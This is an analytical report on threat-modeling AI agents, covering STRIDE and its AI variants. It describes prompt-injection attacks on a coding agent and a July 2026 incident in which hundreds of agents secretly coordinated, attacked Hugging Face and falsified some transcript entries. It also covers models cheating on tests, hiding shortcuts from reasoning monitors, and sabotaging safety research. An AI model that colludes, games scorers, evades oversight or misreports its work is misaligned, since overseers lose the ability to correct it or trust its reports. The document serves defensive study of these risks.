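Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the resulting version, "STRIDE per element". Engineers draw the system as external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running code), data stores and data flows, then check each element for the threats that usually affect its type. For a stored file, they would check for leaks but not impersonation, because a file has no identity to fake. A typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, and the engineers drawing it may have had only two hours of training.

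Shostack says STRIDE covers the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and that other organisations might need to extend or replace it. STRIDE doesn't rank threats. Microsoft later added a scoring scheme called DREAD, which Shostack criticises for producing numbers without defining their scales.

### A coding agent, letter by letter

Suppose a software company gives its developers a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks. The agent can read and edit the company's code repository and fetch web pages. It also has a stored access token for uploading code to the company's hosting service. The model runs on an AI provider's servers.

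A developer types "Fix the bug in ticket 212". A program called the harness combines this request, the ticket and the relevant code into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with a proposed action, such as fetching a page of documentation. The harness fetches the page, adds its text to the prompt and sends the prompt back. After several rounds the model proposes uploading a fix, and the harness uses the token to do it. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls the harness the natural place to enforce rules, because every action the model proposes has to pass through it.

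The diagram needs at least four trust boundaries. One separates the agent from the web, where anyone can publish. Another separates it from the tickets, which customers can file. A third surrounds the token, and a fourth lies between the company and the AI provider, which receives the company's code.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker registers a fake web tool under almost the same name as the real one | Tie each tool name to one verified server |
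| Tampering | Integrity | An outside contributor alters the file that tells the agent how to work on the project | Have a person review changes, and verify the file before loading it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A developer denies telling the agent to delete some code, and the log shows only a shared token | Give the agent its own identity, and log who requested each action |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Hidden text on a web page gets the agent to send the token to a stranger | Keep the token where the model can't read it, and restrict outgoing traffic |
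| Denial of service | Availability | A maze of links keeps the agent busy until it has spent the month's budget | Limit time, tool calls and spending per task |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer who may only file tickets writes one that gets the agent to change the live product | Let the agent propose changes, and require a person to approve them |

None of these defences depends on understanding how the model reaches its decisions. Such attacks are realistic. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text on Microsoft's code-management platform can steer coding agents into reading sensitive data with a developer's permissions.

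### Instructions and data in the same text

The hidden text in these examples is a prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds invisible text with instructions for the model to approve the application. David C warns security engineers against treating prompt injection as a familiar problem.

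In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from the developer or a stranger. David C therefore thinks engineers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own.

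This undermines the diagram as well as the model, because a trust boundary is useful only if something enforces it. The company can draw one between the agent and the web, but once the harness has pasted a web page into the prompt, nothing inside the model reliably stops it from treating the page as trusted.

Models have become much better at resisting these attacks, though results depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model controlled a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

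Claude Opus 5 did far better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The browser result is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming real attackers use similar methods. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that books meetings, but if an agent can reach the files of a dangerous model, most security engineers would also want a barrier outside the agent's own model.

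David C recommends designing for the possibility that the model will be fooled, and passes on a rule: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The coding agent would lose its token as soon as it read a public web page. The rule is safe, but a developer would have to step in whenever the agent looked up documentation before uploading a fix.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees with a colleague that agents at risk of attack should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no accessible passwords. In the incident that prompted this advice, a safety filter separate from the model allowed malware to start. The model noticed the malware running and tried to stop it, but the filter blocked the command. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction,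 so even perfect resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented the attack.

### One agent in several roles

STRIDE per element saves work by giving each element one type, but an agent fits several. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an agent as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The coding agent runs like a service, stores what it has read, carries text from the web into the repository and acts with the developer's authority. An action logged under the developer's name might therefore come from the developer's decision, the model's mistake or a stranger's instruction.

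In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg described a similar problem in a section called "Beyond the basic threats". They discussed privilege misuse, such as an administrator browsing an untrusted website while logged in with full powers. They thought software alone couldn't completely solve it, and called for policies and procedures as well. A coding agent that reads the web while holding a developer's token routinely does much the same thing.

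The same section mentions trust abuse, in which software from a trusted supplier violates a user's privacy. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a recent example. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. It has said it will stop. A company that placed its cloud provider inside the trust boundary in its threat model would have missed this.

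One response is to model the agent as a potential insider threat from the start, as Bishop Fox notes some organisations do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends having other software decide whether to permit an action, with the model's output as one input. For the coding agent, a separate program would then check a request to upload code against what the developer may change, however persuasive the model's reasons were.

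### Boundaries that move

A diagram can also become wrong while the agent is running, even if nobody changes the agent's tools or permissions. Suppose the coding agent starts a task with nothing secret in its prompt, so fetching web pages is harmless. If it later opens a file that contains customer records, every web request after that is a possible leak, because the agent could put a customer's details in the address it requests.

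An agent might check at the first step of a task that it has permission to edit a file, then edit the file at the fifth step, after an administrator has withdrawn that permission. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that software for building agents rarely checks again. Rechecking before each action would fix the flaw but slow the agent down.

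### Attacks made of permitted steps

Listing threats one component at a time can miss an attack in which every component behaves as intended. The coding agent is allowed to read configuration files and fetch web pages. If it reads a password in a configuration file and then includes it in a web request, it has leaked the password through two permitted steps. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes reading sensitive local data and then using the network as one unsafe combination.

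Kohnfelder and Garg knew that serious attacks often have several steps, but they described one minor break-in leading to another and advised finding the weakest link. An attack that combines an AI agent's tools may involve no break-in. Checking every combination of tools also quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 10 tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools and 720 ordered sets of three, before considering what the agent does with each tool.

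*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) gives a more elaborate example for AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents. A user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. One part of the agent checks that the payment terms match the request, but a recent update to its prompt lets it accept differences that seem justified. According to the merchant's catalogue, a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. The checker accepts this, the user sees no warning and approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera. Every signature is valid, so checking the signatures would not detect the overcharge.

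Research that checks each tool call separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely models use tools, scored calls this way and acknowledges that the method would miss a model that looked up a patient list and a medication database, then combined them to reveal restricted information. It also cites an experiment in which harmful sequences of individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time.

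A better defence is to track the data through the whole task. The harness could record that the agent has read a secret and block outgoing traffic from then on. This would stop the password leak whichever tools the agent used, but it would also block some legitimate work, and it works only if somebody has labelled the secret.

### ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI

Several researchers have tried to adapt STRIDE to AI. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe use of tools and corruption of the agent's memory or reasoning. The software uses several AI models that can interpret images to read a system diagram, and another model combines their findings into one threat model.

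The extra letter helps teams remember to look for these attacks, but it overlaps with the original six. Those each correspond to a property that an attacker violates, whereas "A" describes how an attacker gets in. For example, a web page that tricks the coding agent into revealing its token belongs under both "A" and information disclosure.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but their paper demonstrates the system without giving figures for how many real threats it finds or how many false ones it reports. They trained the image-reading models on part of a set of about 1,200 artificial records. They report how the models' errors changed during training, and acknowledge signs of overfitting, meaning that the models did worse on examples they hadn't trained on. In one of the sample outputs they show, a model found only a prompt injection before training,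 and afterwards also found memory corruption and unsafe tool use.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters but change their meanings.

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data |
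| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Nobody can trace a harmful output because the logs were off |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions to a medical model reveal patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Special inputs make the model use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A user talks the model out of its safety rules |

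These new meanings draw attention to the model, which the original checklist barely covers. But a team that used them in place of the old ones could overlook ordinary attacks. For example, a customer whose ticket gets the coding agent to change the live product has gained privileges, even though the model may not have broken any safety rule.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI on one chatbot in a sandbox. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten of each of five kinds, and ran each three times. The attacks' success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they added simple defences, which removed formatting from incoming documents and clearly marked emails as outside content. The result is encouraging for those defences but is weak evidence about STRIDE-AI itself, because nobody tried the original STRIDE on the same chatbot. Some of the figures also can't be exact. Each kind of attack had 30 trials,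 so the reported success rate of 85% for one kind would mean 25.5 successes.

STRIDE-AI still ranks threats with a matrix that multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, so it has the same faults as other risk matrices. Its top impact level includes both a leak of personal data and a complete bypass of a model's safety rules, so a leaked customer list could get the same impact score as help with a biological weapon.

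### MAESTRO

Huang (2025) proposed a different approach, MAESTRO, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers: the underlying model, its data, the software for building agents, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider world of agents and users. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the server running an agent, plants false data in the agent's store, and so corrupts the next version of the model.

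Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks its scope is too narrow for threats such as poisoned training data. That is a little harsh, since poisoning training data is a form of tampering, which is one of STRIDE's six categories. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a list of 38 threats to a common protocol for connecting models to tools, each of which fits one of the six. STRIDE's categories can label most attacks once somebody has thought of them, but a separate and more important question is whether they help people think of attacks in the first place.

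Huang's post didn't evaluate MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) later applied it to one prototype agent that monitors a computer network, and showed that attackers could slow the agent by replaying network traffic and mislead it by altering its stored logs. STRIDE already covered both kinds of attack in 1999, the first as denial of service and the second as tampering.

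In the most informative comparison, Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to AP2, then ran an automated version of STRIDE once on each of five designs. The STRIDE runs fully identified 19 of the 48 threats, partly identified 13 and missed 16. They found no threats outside the catalogue. They at least partly identified eight of the nine threats to authority, but only three of the seven threats to accountability.

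This suggests that MAESTRO can find threats that a quick STRIDE analysis misses, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers built the catalogue themselves and compared it with single runs of an automated tool, so a skilled human using STRIDE might have found more. An AI model judged which threats the tool had missed, and the researchers checked only its reported matches by hand, not its reported misses. Two outside experts confirmed only that the 16 threats were valid and distinct. Aviv and colleagues wanted to include ASTRIDE, but found no public files that would let them reproduce its analyses.

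### Microsoft's guidance for 2026

Microsoft now treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. For the coding agent, the team would add to the diagram the step in which the harness combines the request, the ticket and the web page, and would record where each piece of text came from. Microsoft finds that AI systems fail more often in gaps between components, where everyone assumed that something else was enforcing the rules, than at their most obvious boundaries.

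The guidance also covers accidents. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine review, so it read all the computer's stored settings instead and leaked live passwords. No attacker was involved. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat already included accidents, but a team that looks only for attackers would probably miss this accident.

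Microsoft advises teams to decide early what the system must never do, and to build limits into the design on the assumption that the model will sometimes misunderstand. The goal is to contain the damage, since nobody can prevent every failure. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists the drawbacks, including more complex systems, slower responses and more work for human reviewers. Neither document reports testing whether teams that follow the advice find more threats or have fewer incidents.

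### What STRIDE secures and what it doesn't ask

STRIDE remains a good way to protect the things around a model, particularly its weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A weights file is an ordinary data store that only a short list of people and programs may use. An attacker could steal it, alter it, impersonate an engineer to reach it or erase the record of having done so, and STRIDE's six categories cover all of these. Microsoft (2026) advises giving weights and training data as much protection as source code. STRIDE also suits tools and credentials because any use of them, like any use of the weights, is either authorised or not.

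Weight theft matters for catastrophic risk as well as for the company's losses, because thieves could remove the filters from stolen weights. A good security threat model therefore helps protect the safeguards that a harm threat model depends on.

But STRIDE has no category for authorised use that is dangerous. Suppose a customer with a paid account asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious, and the model gives useful advice. The customer used a real name, altered nothing and left a complete log. The advice came from published research, so the model revealed no secret. The service stayed available, and the customer gained no new privileges. None of the six STRIDE categories applies, even if the advice later contributes to thousands of deaths.

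STRIDE-AI would catch this case if the customer had persuaded the model to ignore a safety rule, but not if the developer had never written one. To find the case where no rule exists, the company needs a harm threat model that starts from the deaths and works back to what the model contributed. STRIDE has a similar gap for an AI system that pursues its own aims, because such a system could also do harm within its permissions.

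## When the AI system is itself the adversary

Threat modelers usually treat the attacker as separate from the system, which doesn't work if the system is the attacker. Suppose an AI company uses its own model to write training code, run safety tests on the next model and summarise the logs for managers. If that model is misaligned, it could do harm without anyone breaking in, using the permissions the company gave it.

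Security teams tend to assume, often without writing it down, that an attacker is separate from the system, has roughly known skill, has a motive that defenders can guess, and can't rewrite the evidence that defenders rely on.

### Four assumptions about the attacker

An AI company can lock out outside attackers without hurting its business, but it can't do the same to a misaligned model that writes its code, because the model needs access to the code to do that work. A bank has the same problem with its cashiers, who need access to the money.

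Defenders also plan for attackers with a certain level of skill. A dentist's office prepares for phishing gangs, not for a foreign intelligence service. An AI company estimates its model's skill from capability tests, which may understate what the model can do, especially when it can work with other copies of itself. The estimate is also out of date as soon as the company switches to a newer model.

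Motives are even harder to specify. A jeweller locks up the diamonds because thieves want things they can sell, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a misaligned model would want. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes transcripts of models covertly sabotaging AI research because they objected to the experiment, a motive few security teams would list. Anthropic's researchers also try to determine whether a model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two cases need different safeguards. They look at what the model appeared to believe, what else it could have done and how it behaved in similar runs. They also read its written reasoning, but cautiously, because it may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision.

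Conventional threat models allow for an attacker who tampers with logs, which STRIDE covers under tampering and repudiation. The usual defence is to keep a copy of the logs where the attacker can't reach it. That helps much less if the attacker is an AI system that also designs the tests and summarises the results.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals by itself. It must also be plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The sabotage can be deliberate or inadvertent, so a company can apply the threshold without first determining the model's goals.

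Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training and deployment and the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may be simple, based mostly on what the model can't do. Later it will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't sabotage anything unnoticed, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive.

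Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because future models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The row contains no probabilities, so two developers could disagree about whether an argument is "strong", and nothing in the policy would settle the disagreement.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and reached private records there. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent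 six days at OpenAI for the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken in the required way. Many agents therefore had impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway.

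Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they acted as if a scorer would read their records and disqualify cheats. Hundreds of agents attacked another company, largely to learn how to defeat this check, which METR understands did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. A threat modeler who had correctly guessed that the agents wanted a high score would still have struggled to predict the attack.

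| Assumption | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the system | The agents ran on OpenAI's computers with access that OpenAI had given them | Not for OpenAI, though they were outsiders to Hugging Face |
| Roughly known skill | As a group, they reached milestones that METR thinks even long-running single agents probably couldn't | No |
| Guessable motive | The aim of passing the test was ordinary, but the route to it wasn't | Partly |
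| Can't rewrite the evidence | About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries | Partly |

The falsified entries were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had erased evidence, but couldn't rule it out, since successful tampering might leave no trace.

The group's skill surprised people who follow AI closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, who had access to the transcripts, gives the personal opinion that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get.

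An earlier warning came on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI. Staff paused some evaluations while they investigated, fixed the vulnerability they found, switched to a fresh copy of the affected service and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were again communicating without permission. Fixing the vulnerability was the right step under a security threat model, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another one.

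A threat model limited to released products would have excluded the main source of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of this prototype, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

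None of this shows that the agents wanted to cause a catastrophe. In the cases METR saw, agents that considered altering their records wrote about fooling an automated scorer, never humans. The test also called for hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to run it. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI also chose which dates METR could investigate and was allowed to redact non-public information, although METR states that every important redaction was marked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

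### The AI as a possible malicious insider

Many security practitioners would say that organizations already know how to deal with insiders, meaning attackers who have authorized access. Banks, casinos and intelligence agencies all employ people who might betray them. Anthropic also applies the term to AI systems. Its planned system for logging AI development is supposed to catch "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

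Least privilege, which means giving each worker only the access the job requires, applies well to AI systems. It limits the damage whether the model is malicious, mistaken or following a stranger's instructions, so nobody has to guess the motive. But a job can require a lot of access, and in July the agents began communicating using only the permissions they needed for ordinary work.

Separation of duties also applies to AI systems, but it may protect less when copies of the same model fill both roles. A bank might require one employee to request a large payment and another to approve it. If each would independently let through 10% of fraudulent payments, only 1% would get past both. If an AI company has one copy of a model write code and another review it, the two may share the same blind spots or aims. In the worst case, the reviewer lets through every flaw the writer introduces, and the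 failure rate stays at 10%. A human reviewer or a quite different model would restore some independence.

Companies can log an AI system far more completely than a person. An employer can't record an employee's thoughts, whereas METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens (roughly 1.5 million words), and about five working years to read 100 transcripts of that length.

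The comparison between a new model and a new employee starts to fail at vetting. A company can talk to an employee's former managers, check for a criminal record, and look at years of behaviour that nobody arranged as a test, but for a model it has only test results. Testing has one advantage over an interview, since the company can put a model through the same situation 1,000 times with small changes. But the company built the situation, and the model may recognise it as a test.

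Deterrence depends on the insider having something to lose. A dishonest engineer risks losing a salary and a reputation and going to prison, and an AI agent faces none of these risks. The nearest thing to a punishment in July was a failing score, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. Punishing bad behaviour during training isn't really deterrence, because it changes the model instead of giving it a reason to hold back, and the change may not be the one the developers wanted.

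A human insider is also one person in one place. A thief who needs accomplices has to approach colleagues who might report the plan, so most companies worry chiefly about individuals. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts METR's count with the earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible. METR looked at 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Few conspiracies among employees could recruit that large a share of colleagues. The agents that joined acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

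The insider model is useful mainly for limiting what an AI system can do. A company also needs to judge how trustworthy the system is to fill in the likelihood column of a risk matrix, and the model is much less useful for that.

### Evidence that the AI helped to produce

The strongest objection to the insider approach is that the investigators may not be independent of the system they are investigating. A bank that suspects a cashier of fraud brings in auditors who don't work for the cashier. An AI company may have no equivalent, because its models help to write the tests, run them, read the logs and draft the analysis. The system could then influence its own rating in the risk register.

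METR's investigation ran into a version of this problem. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, so they used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to have copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. The copies wrote well over 1,000 pages and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, a copy's account did not make clear that the agent had done something plainly malicious and deceptive.

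METR saw no evidence that the analysis copies were lying, and ordinary error would explain the faults it found. But it couldn't rule out deception, and it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The main findings probably hold, since the number of messages and the attack itself don't depend on how a model interpreted anybody's reasoning, but the conclusions about motive are less certain.

Anthropic deals with suspect evidence most directly in its recommendations for the automated-research threshold. By then, AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be good at manipulating evidence. Anthropic advises developers to meet very high standards of evidence and to analyse carefully whether AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. The concern is reasonable, but the recommendation may apply too late. In July, METR had to rely on a model involved in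 the incident it was investigating, although no one had announced that AI research was fully automated.

The case for safety in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) included claims that the model had weak deception abilities on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. For each claim, the researchers considered whether the model's deception could significantly distort the evidence.

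Defenders of the insider approach can reasonably reply that auditors never rely on a suspect's own ledger and get statements directly from the bank. METR did some checking of this kind. It traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which METR used to check its reconstructed timeline.

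Reading a small sample of transcripts can detect widespread misconduct but could easily miss one successful act of sabotage. If people read 100 randomly chosen transcripts and find nothing wrong, the true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 1,300 transcripts, that would be up to 39 bad ones.

### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. AI models can have both. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found examples of each when it gave five models a set of hacking tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, describes a model with a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying, ran code that contacted outside internet services and set off a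 security alert. This failure was evident, and staff tightened the test system afterwards. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated at least once and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal every case either.

Engineers handle hidden failures by testing equipment on a schedule. If a standby pump breaks down once every ten years on average and engineers test it once a year, each breakdown goes unnoticed for about six months, so the pump is out of order roughly 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5). Testing twice a year halves that. The calculation is valid because a pump runs no better during a test than in an emergency.

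An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, in which case testing it more often doesn't reveal a failure any sooner. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking.

Developers can also accidentally turn visible failures into hidden ones. Google trained a model with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways of passing a check without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed in October that the penalty had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. To estimate the effect of such a penalty, Google's researchers analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon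 Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If 26% more signs of cheating means 26% more cheating, every 100 shortcuts at the start of training became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
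| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

While the problem got worse, a company would have recorded a 10% improvement if it counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned, and a 61% improvement if it counted suspicious words. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This was one small run, and the signs of cheating are only a proxy. Still, it is direct evidence for the reliability engineer's fear that training can hide a fault instead of removing it.

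A conventional risk matrix, which rates likelihood and severity, could give the same score to an agent that openly deletes the wrong folder and one that deletes it and lies about it. The incident chart in METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) separates the two cases by plotting how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions against what it did to avoid detection. However, the chart describes incidents that somebody has already found.

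### Why a low measured rate may not be a low likelihood

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

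The range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November, and they scored 18.6% and 8.0%, respectively.

Gray Swan's 0.8% is a rate per run, so copying it into the likelihood column of a risk register would be a mistake. The British scale, on which 0.8% falls in the second-lowest column, measures likelihood over a period of years. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would see about 80 cheats a day. Nearly all of them would be trivial, and the 0.8% figure doesn't measure how often the same model would sabotage a safety test.

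Rates also depend heavily on the task. The UK institute recorded cheating attempts in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. MIRI cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming benchmark. A model's score on 25 scenarios may be a poor guide to how it behaves on a task it can't complete honestly, the situation that set off the July attack.

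Most tests also study agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that measured only agents without a cheating neighbour would underestimate the rate among those with one by a factor of 22.

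Some cheating also goes undetected. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so the benchmark includes planted opportunities to cheat that software can check automatically. This makes the count of cheats much more trustworthy for the planted opportunities, but it can't include cheats the designers didn't anticipate.

It isn't clear how much ordinary cheating reveals about catastrophic risk. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. This suggests a connection, although all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure. The UK institute cautions that cheating doesn't imply that a model intends to deceive as a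 person would.

A model that did have such an intention would be the hardest case, because it would have a reason to score well. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is hiding dangerous aims. An honest model passes the company's cheating test 95% of the time, while a deceptive one recognises the test and always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is:

(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 1.05%

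After the good test result, the chance that the company's model is deceptive is very slightly higher than before. If the test would expose a deceptive model nine times out of ten, a pass would cut that chance to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often a test would expose a real deceptive model that was trying to pass.

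## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Risk matrices and quantified models both require someone to estimate a likelihood, and neither can correct an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Researchers can measure some of the inputs to an estimate, such as how much an AI model helps a beginner in a laboratory trial, or how often hidden text on a web page takes control of a coding agent. Nobody can measure whether a future AI system would try to take control from people, because that system doesn't exist yet. Many estimates combine inputs that can be measured with inputs that can't. In the invented terrorism example, a trial could help estimate the success rate, but the number of attempts depends on what terrorists decide to do.

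### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

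Participants got goals, a safety course and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

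Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

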